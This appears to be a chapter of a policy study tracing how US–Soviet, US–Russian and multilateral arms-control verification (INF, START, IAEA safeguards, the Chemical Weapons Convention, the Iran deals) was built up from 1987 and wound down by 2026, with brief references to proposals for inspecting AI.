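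The two superpowers also improved the way they warned each other. On 15 September 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, with computers and fax machines linked by satellite. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had proposed centres for managing crises, but the governments built a narrower, permanent channel for routine messages. The centres were originally meant to carry the missile-launch warnings required by the 1971 accidents agreement, along with messages under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Less than three months later the INF Treaty gave them a much larger task, for which officials had to design more than three dozen standard messages. This is one of the clearest cases of an early measure helping a later one. By 1987 the duty to warn had its own office, with staff who could handle hundreds of such messages.

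### Washington drops "anywhere, anytime"

At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle. On 4 March 1987, the United States proposed a draft treaty with a comprehensive verification system. Its most demanding provision was a right to inspect undeclared sites on request, which American officials summed up as "anywhere, anytime". By July, according to the State Department, Soviet negotiators had agreed to exchange data, allow inspection of missile stocks and facilities, and have inspectors present when missiles were destroyed. Moscow also said it could accept inspection on demand, as long as American bases and factories were open on the same terms.

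In late August Washington withdrew the proposal. It argued publicly that the two sides were now heading for a complete ban on these missiles, which would need less verification than a limit. This was partly right, but a ban does not give inspectors access to undeclared sites, which was the purpose of inspection on demand.

The other reason was what Soviet inspectors might see. A reciprocal right would have applied to intelligence facilities, weapons laboratories and private companies' plants, in the United States and possibly on allied territory. Even under the narrower treaty that emerged, Harahan reports, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were concerned about Soviet inspectors on US bases, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation selected the new inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. The United States had been proposing on-site inspection to Moscow for more than 30 years,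 but while Moscow refused, Washington had little reason to work out what it would have to show in return.

The final treaty therefore limited inspectors to places the inspected side had declared, now or in the past. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, said after the first round of visits that inspectors could come back more confident about a particular site, but this was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

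### One missile, from declaration to destruction

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave each side three years to destroy its missiles. The ban lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), but by then the inspections had run their full 13 years.

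The whole system depended on a memorandum attached to the treaty, which listed the number of missiles and launchers at each base, depot and other facility as of 1 November 1987. It included site plans, photographs and technical dimensions, and gave each site's latitude and longitude to a precision of about 30 metres. The SALT II declarations had given only national totals.

The treaty text published by the State Department lists nine SS-20s at Postavy, in what is now Belarus. What happened to any one of them shows how the measures worked together.

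When the treaty was signed, the list included the missile, its launcher, its launch canister and the structure that housed the launcher. Once the treaty was in force, the missile could lawfully be only in its declared deployment area, at a declared support facility such as a repair depot, or in transit. A trip outside the deployment area could last at most 25 days. Within 48 hours of the trip's end, Moscow had to report the times and places of departure and arrival, the means of transport, and the missile's position at least once every four days during the trip. American analysts could compare that report with their own satellite photographs.

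In July or August 1988, a team of up to ten American inspectors carried out a baseline inspection to check the list. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in Moscow but named the base only after landing, and Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get it there. The inspectors had 24 hours on site and could look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a listed item. A closed SS-20 canister counted as a missile unless the Soviet side could prove that it was empty.

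At least 30 days before destroying missiles, Moscow had to announce the date, the place, the number and type of weapons, and the base they came from. Regiments had to leave as complete units, and missiles had to travel separately from their launchers so that nobody could fire them on the way. At Kapustin Yar, one of the Soviet elimination sites, crews blew up SS-20s while American inspectors watched. Moscow then had 48 hours to report the destruction and had to show the lower total in its next six-monthly data update.

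When the base was empty, Moscow announced its closure and the Americans had 60 days to carry out a close-out inspection. They could return later, because former bases remained open to short-notice inspections. Each side could make 20 of these a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

The quota was small compared with the roughly 120 Soviet sites open to short-notice visits. If the Americans had chosen 20 different sites at random each year, any given site would have had about a one-in-six chance of a visit in a year and a 42% chance over three years. Inspections on that scale were unlikely to find one small violation quickly. But a government that brought missiles back to several old bases would have risked an inspection at each one every year until 2001, and satellites could help the inspectors choose where to go.

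The warheads did not go through these procedures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that each side could adapt them for weapons the treaty did not cover. Inspectors verified the destruction of missiles, launchers and related equipment, which are large, distinctive and much less secret than the warheads.

### 207 days from signature to inspection

On the day of the signing, the United States had no organisation to carry out the inspections. Brigadier General Eugene Daniel, who led the planning, told Harahan that there were "no people for a new agency, no structure", only a concept in the treaty. Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. About 40 people reported for work on 8 February, and by mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors. On 7 April, Lajoie began mock inspections, though two of his colonels had advised him to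 postpone them. The mock inspections eventually covered all the American sites. The first real team landed in Moscow on 1 July. It began inspecting an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Byelorussia, a minute after midnight Greenwich time on 2 July, 207 days after the signing and 31 days after the treaty took effect.

The agency could move this fast because it borrowed most of what it needed from the armed forces, which already had Russian linguists, former attachés in Moscow, officers who had commanded missile units, and transport aircraft. The planners put the agency in the Department of Defense partly for this reason. The other candidate, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had only 188 staff. American and Soviet officials also met three times that spring and settled more than a hundred practical questions, including which measuring tools, cameras and torches an inspector could carry. But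 nine disagreements over what the treaty text meant had to go up to ministers, and the US Senate delayed its final debate until both sides had signed a clarification in May.

The inspectors started with these declarations, which both sides had updated to 1 June 1988:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declared sites | 31 | 130 |
| Missiles | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers | 289 | 825 |
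| All items under the treaty | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Baseline inspections received | 31 | 114 |

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out a combined 145 baseline inspections in 60 days. All the countries in the Stockholm agreement had together made five inspections in all of 1987. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed all 2,692 declared missiles, on schedule.

This treaty introduced verification measures in the usual order, but in less than seven months. The two sides exchanged detailed data when they signed, had to send notifications from 1 June 1988 and could send inspectors from 1 July. They began continuous monitoring, the most intrusive measure, without first gaining experience with the others. The first resident monitors reached their posts on 2 July, the same day as the first baseline inspection.

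The system was much better at checking declared missiles than at finding undeclared ones. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had handed them over before the signing and left them off its list. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also turned out to have some. Moscow argued that the missiles were no longer Soviet and so fell outside the treaty, while Washington accused it of negotiating in bad faith. American inspectors had by then visited declared Soviet sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but even accurate counts at those sites would not have revealed missiles that belonged to other countries.

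### Two factory gates

Without permanent monitors at the factory gate, the Soviet Union could have kept producing the banned SS-20 under cover of the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. Late in the negotiations, the Soviet side said that it would go on assembling the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The same plant had assembled the SS-20. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway wagons, so a satellite photograph of a wagon could not show which missile was inside.

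The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 people at Votkinsk around the clock. They could patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and measure vehicles and railway wagons as they left, but not enter the plant. The most reliable outward difference between the missiles was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The Americans planned to pass each missile wagon through a large X-ray scanner to see the stage inside its closed canister. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and have it opened.

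According to Harahan, the scanner was still not working after a year, because Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings and Soviet officials had to approve the equipment. Meanwhile, the monitors relied on tape measures, visual checks and the eight openings. They lived at the plant from July 1988, but Washington did not regard the monitoring as fully operational until it included the scanner.

In return, Soviet monitors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. They had less to find, because the United States was not building any permitted missile that could be mistaken for a banned one, but their presence made the arrangement reciprocal. The monitors watched 400 to 500 vehicles a week and measured any load as big as the first stage of a Pershing II. The plant was private property and still made other rocket motors, so the US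 government had to arrange access and security with a company that had not negotiated the treaty.

Reciprocity also affected daily life at the two gates. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how their colleagues were being treated in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Magna to see for themselves. The treaty created the Special Verification Commission to handle disputes that could not be settled at the sites, and it first met in June 1988. The commission had the same role under the INF Treaty as the Standing Consultative Commission had under SALT, but it also had daily reports from people at the sites. Its December 1989 agreement rewrote many of the procedures for both gates.

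The monitors stayed for 13 years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had absorbed the inspection agency, told The Moscow Times (2012) that "growing trust" had helped the two countries keep working together to dismantle weapons. The people who did the work may well have come to trust one another, but the rules at Votkinsk did not require them to, and nobody relaxed the checks on the grounds that earlier canisters had held the right missile.

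### Measuring each other's explosions

The two sides also made progress on their dispute over underground tests. The treaties of 1974 and 1976 were still unratified when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their December 1987 summit to let each side measure an explosion at the other's test site. They called this the Joint Verification Experiment.

Soviet scientists took part in a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists took part in one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. At each site, the visitors lowered a cable into the ground close to the nuclear device. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster, so the record gives the yield without assuming how well the region's rock carries seismic waves. The hosts also made their own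 measurements. Both countries recorded the two explosions on distant seismographs too, and each handed over the yields of five of its past tests.

American analysts could now calibrate the seismic formula, *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, with a Soviet yield they had measured themselves. For example, if *b* is 0.75 and the cable measurement gives a yield of 120 kilotons for a test of magnitude 6.1, then *a* is about 4.54 at that site. They could then use that value to estimate the yields of other tests there from seismic records alone.

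The cable method came from the 1976 treaty, which had provided for it only at peaceful explosions. In 1988 the two governments tried it at weapon test sites. In June 1990 they signed new verification protocols that let each side measure by cable any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and send inspectors to any above 35 kilotons, far below the 150 kilotons at which the 1976 treaty had required observers. The Senate then consented, and both treaties took effect in December.

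In this case one step did lead to the next. Negotiators wrote down a method, scientists tested it together, and governments then made it a legal right. There was also a practical link with the missile inspections. Harahan describes a small office in the US embassy in Moscow that supported visits under the Stockholm Document, the INF Treaty and the Joint Verification Experiment.

### START I and the weapons that stayed

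The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) had been under negotiation since 1982, with a break after the walkout of 1983. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads, by agreed counting rules, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. American officials had told Congress in 1988 that the INF Treaty was a precursor to START I. The new treaty adopted the INF Treaty's verification measures: a detailed declaration with regular updates, messages through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, baseline and close-out inspections, short-notice visits, and monitors at factory gates.

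START I was harder to verify because most of the weapons would remain in service and inspectors had to check a limit instead of a ban. The data exchange was therefore much larger, covering the number, location, movements and technical features of all of each side's strategic missiles, launchers and bombers. Mobile missiles also had individual serial numbers that inspectors could check against the declaration.

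The State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* set out the procedures for START I's twelve types of inspection, not counting the permanent monitors. Most types adapted something from the INF Treaty, but one went further than any earlier agreement by checking the number of warheads on a missile in service. SALT II had relied on assumptions about that number, whereas START I set a declared number for each missile type and let inspectors choose an individual missile to check. The host covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors confirmed that the missile carried no more than the declared number.

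START I also addressed the old complaint about encrypted signals from test flights. It banned encryption, with limited exceptions, and required each side to hand over its recordings after a flight, so analysts no longer had to rely on what they could intercept. These rules revealed more technical information than many inspections did, without requiring anyone to cross a border to collect it.

Permanent monitoring continued at Votkinsk and began at plants in Pavlohrad, Ukraine, and Promontory, Utah. Verification still relied on satellites too. American crews cut up retired B-52 bombers with a giant blade and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for three months so Russian satellites could photograph them.

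In 1988, Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, and Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, told the Senate that START I might include some form of "anytime, anywhere" inspection. The final treaty did not go that far, but it named a few plants that inspectors could visit on suspicion of secret missile assembly. For any other undeclared site, a government could ask for a special visit, and the other side could refuse. Although both governments had accepted hundreds of inspections, neither would let the other choose freely where to inspect.

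START I also took much longer to put into practice. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four had to join the treaty, and the last three had to agree to give up nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect on 5 December 1994, and its first baseline inspections began in March 1995, 43 months after the signing. The INF Treaty partly filled the gap. Six of the new states had sites open to inspection under that treaty, and four of them took an active part in carrying it out. American monitors stayed at the Votkinsk gate throughout the Soviet breakup.

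## 1991 to 2015: inspection regimes adopted without a long build-up

The first INF inspectors reached a Soviet base 207 days after the signing, but by then the two governments had spent 15 years verifying agreements by satellite. Between 1991 and 2015, other governments admitted inspectors after a much shorter build-up, or sometimes none.

| | Political decision | First inspection | Interval |
|---|---|---|---:|
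| Iraq, nuclear | 3 April 1991 | 14 May 1991 | 41 days |
| Iraq, chemical | 3 April 1991 | 9 June 1991 | 67 days |
| Iraq, missiles | 3 April 1991 | 30 June 1991 | 88 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | June 1997 | over 4 years |
| Iran, daily access | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014 | 57 days |

### Iraq after its defeat

The UN Security Council set ceasefire terms for Iraq in Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, five weeks after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. According to the UN's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to declare what it had within 15 days. Iraq accepted three days later, with its army beaten and its trade under sanctions.

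The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997) describes the nuclear inspectors' rights as "unlimited access to any place and any person at any time". The United States had withdrawn its "anywhere, anytime" proposal in 1987 rather than give Soviet inspectors the same right, but Iraq could not demand anything in return.

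The IAEA's planning team started in mid-April with six people and an empty office. Leslie Thorne (1992), a former member, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that it quickly assembled 35 people, including the agency's own inspectors, weapons specialists lent by governments, and bomb-disposal experts. He attributes the fast start partly to staff who had already worked together. UNSCOM's chemical and missile teams had not worked together before, and they took longer to train. The American agency created for inspections under the US–Soviet INF treaty also acted as the Pentagon's agent to UNSCOM, according to the U.S. Government Manual (1996).

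The first team found most of the nuclear fuel Iraq had declared before the war. But bombing had wrecked the buildings where the team suspected secret work, and someone had since removed the equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a much larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near the main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium by a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned.

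The second team followed the magnets to a military camp. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme, and that month it declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. By 1997 the IAEA had carried out more than 1,000 inspections in Iraq and considered the nuclear weapons programme fully exposed and dismantled.

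UNSCOM took much longer to expose the biological weapons. According to the UN chronology, Iraq denied in April 1991 that it had any such programme and admitted to an offensive one only in July 1995, when UNSCOM's evidence had become irrefutable. It still denied having put the agents into weapons, and admitted doing so only in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons programmes, left for Jordan. A biological programme needs less equipment than uranium enrichment, and much of that equipment has civilian uses, which is probably why free access to buildings helped less.

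Defeat had forced Iraq to let the inspectors in, but Iraq obstructed them throughout, and keeping access took repeated threats. In September 1991 it held an IAEA team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents about its bomb project. It let them leave with the papers after the Security Council's president threatened enforcement. In January 1993 it barred UNSCOM's aircraft and backed down after American, British and French air raids. In 1997 inspectors waiting to enter a site filmed people burning documents and tipping the ash into a river. The inspectors left in 1998, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and did not return until November 2002.

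### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq for years before the war. Its safeguards are the inspections and accounts it uses to check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. They had expanded gradually, and Baker notes that they covered only research reactors at first and later all of a country's nuclear facilities. In Iraq, inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year and saw the declared areas, which by Thorne's estimate took up little more than a quarter of the site. Some of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones they inspected, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*.

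The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that Iraq secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in a declared and inspected research reactor, and extracted plutonium. Iraq extracted only about six grams, but inspectors had missed a violation inside a declared facility as well as the larger ones outside. Years of routine visits had not led to wider access. The IAEA Bulletin reports that even after the discovery, some governments wanted the agency to check declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions".

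By early 1992 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, had obtained three things he considered essential. Member governments confirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, and they agreed to give it more information about where to look. The Security Council promised to act on violations.

North Korea soon tested these powers. In 1992 laboratory analysis indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and satellite images pointed to hidden waste stores. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze the main parts of its programme, with IAEA inspectors permanently in the country. Three years later, the agency still lacked a full account of what North Korea had made.

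South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After revealing this in 1993, it let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary, and they found no sign that its declaration was incomplete. The IAEA used new techniques in both countries, but the results differed, mainly because only one government was willing to open its sites and records.

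A permanent reform took until May 1997, when the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry and give inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also take environmental samples at other locations the agency chooses, to look for traces of undeclared work. The board had approved 46 of these protocols by December 1999, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 138 countries that had put one into effect by December 2021. The agency had needed 41 days to enter Iraq after a war, but the protocol, which countries were free to refuse, took six years to agree on and more than two decades to spread.

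### Chemical weapons: a right nobody has used

Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993. They had not been forced to sign by a defeat, and they had not tried weaker verification in an earlier chemical treaty. From the start, the convention provided for detailed declarations, routine inspections of weapon sites and chemical plants, continuous monitoring of weapons destruction, and a right to request inspections anywhere. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague.

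The Chemical Weapons Convention did not build up verification step by step, but it took a long time to prepare. Negotiators had been working on it since the 1980s, and it took effect only on 29 April 1997. Two weeks earlier, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (1997) had counted 74 ratifications. Inspectors were at a destruction plant in Utah by 1 June, 33 days after it took effect.

Inspectors did best with weapons that governments had declared. India's National Authority CWC reports that eight countries declared and destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, the last of it in Kentucky in July 2023. Robert Mathews, an Australian who helped draft the convention, notes that inspecting these weapons took about 85% of inspection resources in the first six years. Coverage of civilian industry was much thinner. Members had declared more than 4,000 general chemical plants, and by spring 2003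 inspectors had visited just over 100. To protect company secrets, the OPCW adopted instruments with "blinded" software that shows only whether a relevant chemical is present. Its database covered only chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products, so inspectors could miss a new agent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest provision is the challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) explains that any member can request one at any site in another member country, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority (31 votes) within 12 hours. Otherwise it goes ahead and can last up to 84 hours. The inspected country has no right to refuse, unlike under START I.

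In 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year, according to Mathews. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no government has made one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Tucker says governments may be deterred because a request may expose intelligence sources and the accused country may demand an inspection in return. When he wrote, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. It preferred to raise its suspicions privately, often with good results by its own account. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that governments don't use challenge inspections against violators with a great-power patron, so the AI inspectorate they propose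 would respond automatically to unusual computing activity.

After chemical attacks in Syria, which had joined the convention in 2013, the OPCW sent specially arranged missions instead. These missions did not uncover everything the government had. According to a March 2026 briefing, transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), inspectors were working with Syria's new government to find out the full extent of the old government's programme and had visited more than 20 locations in a year.

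The unused right may still have deterred some violations, because a government planning one could not be sure that no one would request an inspection. But Tucker reports that by 2002 some officials feared the right would lose all credibility if nobody used it soon. Practical arrangements have lapsed too. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies.

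### Iran: access in exchange for sanctions relief

Iran had been under IAEA safeguards since 1974, so inspectors were already visiting its enrichment plants when it reached an interim deal with six powers on 24 November 2013. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) traces the pressure on Iran to 2002, when an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work. Security Council sanctions followed. Under the interim deal, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5% for six months and accept closer monitoring in return for limited sanctions relief, which the other governments could reverse.

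The IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) describes new access for inspectors, who could go to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day to check surveillance recordings. Before the deal, according to the Arms Control Association, they had gone to Natanz every two weeks and Fordow every week. The new access also covered uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, under rules that let Iran protect sensitive information. Kimball's *IAEA Confirms Iran Is Complying with First Phase of Nuclear Deal* (2014) reported that daily inspections had begun by 20 January, the day the deal took effect.

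The IAEA could start that quickly because it already had inspectors and equipment in place. It still needed more of both, at an estimated cost of 6 million euros for the first six months, and asked governments to donate 5.5 million of that.

In July 2015 the parties agreed on a longer-term deal, which took effect in January 2016. Iran accepted further limits and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, and the other governments lifted sanctions. In just over two years, inspectors had gone from visiting Natanz every two weeks to visiting daily, and had gained the right to seek access to undeclared sites. The IAEA had called the interim deal a "reciprocal, step-by-step process", so Iran is better evidence that governments can shorten a gradual process than that they can skip it.

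The arrangement depended on both sides keeping their part of the exchange. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA inspections confirmed, and then began to reduce its compliance. Some critics had argued from the start that Iran might be working in secret, which daily visits to Natanz could not rule out.

### What equal rivals could reproduce

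Iraq accepted inspections after a military defeat, a condition that two equal rivals cannot reproduce. The Security Council could back its inspectors in Iraq with sanctions and the threat of force, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto such a resolution against themselves. Sanctions relief would also work differently between equals, because Iran needed relief much more than the countries it was negotiating with, which included China and Russia as well as the United States, needed its trade. Rivals of similar strength could lift restrictions on each other as part of a bargain, but each would probably also want access in return for access, as at Votkinsk and Magna, and would have to decide how much it could safely show.

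Inspectors are easier to arrange, because a government can train them before there is a treaty. The IAEA already had staff to send to Iraq and Iran, and the US armed forces already had staff for the INF inspections. Rivals would probably each need their own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found, in data on 33 treaties, that bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

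Governments can also practise being inspected. At least eight countries, including the United States, India and Pakistan, held trial challenge inspections. British officials concluded from their trials that, with careful preparation, they could offer some access even to the most sensitive buildings. Tucker cautions that the trial teams had only about ten people, and a large site could need many more.

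Rivals need to cooperate earlier on equipment. Iraq had no right to veto the inspectors' instruments, but an equal rival would insist on that right. Rivals could avoid delays like the one over the Votkinsk scanner by testing equipment together in advance, as American and Soviet scientists did with their measuring cables in 1988.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for equal rivals, because the United States and Russia both joined it without having been defeated. They let inspectors into declared stockpiles that they had already agreed to destroy, and neither has used its right to have the other's undeclared sites inspected. If trained inspectors and approved equipment were ready, two rivals could probably start inspecting declared sites within months of an agreement. Inspecting undeclared sites against a government's wishes is much harder. Inspectors managed it in Iraq,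 backed by the threat of force, but not in North Korea.

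## 1995 to 2026: US–Russian inspection shrinks and ends

START I inspections began in March 1995. Over the next three decades, the United States and Russia gave up most of the verification measures they had adopted since 1987. The permanent monitors left in 2009, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Moscow Treaty, which Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed in May 2002, required each country to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. It had no data exchange, notifications or inspections of its own, and it did not define which warheads counted. The Bush administration argued that the two countries were no longer enemies and did not need another treaty as detailed as those of the Cold War.

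By 2002, Americans and Russians had been inspecting each other for 14 years. The US government treated better relations as a reason to ask for less inspection, the opposite of what we would expect if growing confidence led governments to accept deeper inspection.

The Moscow Treaty limited the number of warheads actually deployed. The two governments could still rely on START I, but its inspectors checked a different number. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so a missile listed with ten counted as ten even if it carried only four.

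START I expired on 5 December 2009, and the last American monitors left the missile plant at Votkinsk. Russia had wanted them gone because it was still building new missiles and the United States was not, which left Russian monitors little to watch in return. The successor treaty, New START, did not take effect until 5 February 2011, so for 14 months neither side had a right to inspect the other's missiles.

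### Eighteen inspections instead of 28

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) traces many of START I's provisions to the suspicions of the 1980s. New START's negotiators wanted a system that was cheaper and easier to run.

START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, of four types. According to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), New START allowed 18, of two types. Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight Type Two inspections at sites with only non-deployed weapons.

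At the start of a Type One inspection, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They were now checking the actual number on that missile, not just a ceiling for its type. On the same visit, they also compared the base's records with the treaty's data exchange. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that doing both would have taken two inspections under START I.

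New START also covered fewer sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 in Russia, compared with 70 under START I in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. It quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that there were now "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year". A plain count gives a smaller increase, from 0.40 inspections per site (28 divided by 70) to 0.51 (18 divided by 35). Mullen's figure is right only if each Type One inspection counts as two, which makes 28 inspections at 35 sites, or 0.80 per site. Counting them this way is reasonable for measuring the information collected, but less so for measuring how often a base had to expect visitors.

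Ten warhead counts a year could expose large-scale cheating but would probably miss a small excess. Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles and the inspectors chose at random. Ten checks would have a 65% chance of including at least one overloaded missile. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10%.

The new treaty also gave each side less information in some areas. In place of the monitors at Votkinsk, Russia only had to give notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant. The two sides now shared telemetry only from a number of test flights they agreed on each year, instead of from almost every flight. But every missile and bomber now had a serial number, which START I had required only for mobile missiles. The quota of 18 was therefore a poor guide to how much each side learned, and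 it did not reflect the largest single loss, the permanent monitors.

Both sides used almost all of their inspection rights. By March 2020 they had carried out 328 inspections between them, close to their combined limit of 36 a year over nine years.

### A missile the inspectors never saw

Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and said the missile's range was below the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres. It also made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

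In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he believed Russia had combined two sets of tests to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for testing missiles not meant for use on land. It then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher.

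In January 2019, Russian officers displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign military attachés near Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States announced its withdrawal the next month, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Continued inspections probably would not have prevented this, because inspectors visited only declared sites of declared missiles, and Russia had never declared the 9M729 as a missile the treaty covered. US intelligence found it by other means. The two governments' commission for such disputes met over the missile, but Russia would not admit that it broke the treaty, and the United States rejected its denial.

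### Which measures stopped first

In March 2020 both governments paused New START inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic. They kept exchanging data and notifications, which did not require anyone to travel. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it permitted, but did not resume inspections. The treaty's consultative commission last met that October, according to NBC News' *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty*.

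By June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again. In August Russia refused to admit an American team. Russia complained that Western flight bans and visa rules kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* recounts that the United States accused Russia of misusing a provision for exempting facilities from inspection. American officials also pointed out that inspectors could take commercial flights.

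On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended the treaty and stopped sending all the data and notifications it required. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), Washington responded by withholding the data update due on 30 March, and from 1 June it also withheld notifications and telemetry and revoked the Russian inspectors' visas. It still published its own overall totals in May, a small part of what it would normally have sent to Moscow.

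| Measure | Last in normal use | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent monitors | December 2009 | START I expired and New START did not provide for them |
| On-site inspections | March 2020 | Pandemic pause, then Russian refusal in August 2022 |
| Consultative commission | October 2021 | Russia declined to meet |
| Data exchange | September 2022 | Russian suspension, then US response |
| Treaty notifications | February 2023 (Russia), May 2023 (US) | Russian suspension, then US response |
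| Missile-launch warnings | Continuing in August 2026 | |

The two countries thus dropped these measures in roughly the reverse of the usual order, starting with the most intrusive. Intrusiveness only partly explains this, since inspections stopped when they did because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia cut off data and notifications together. The remaining measures were also much less useful without inspections. For almost three years the two sides exchanged warhead figures that neither could check on site, and the State Department considered most notifications useful mainly in combination with inspections.

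The launch warnings survived because they did not depend on New START. The two governments had agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range missiles, and in 1989 to announce major strategic exercises. The US government said in June 2023 that it was still sending both kinds of notice. In August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia still sent launch notifications to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Both sides benefit from these warnings even when relations are bad, but the warnings provide no evidence of how many warheads the other side has.

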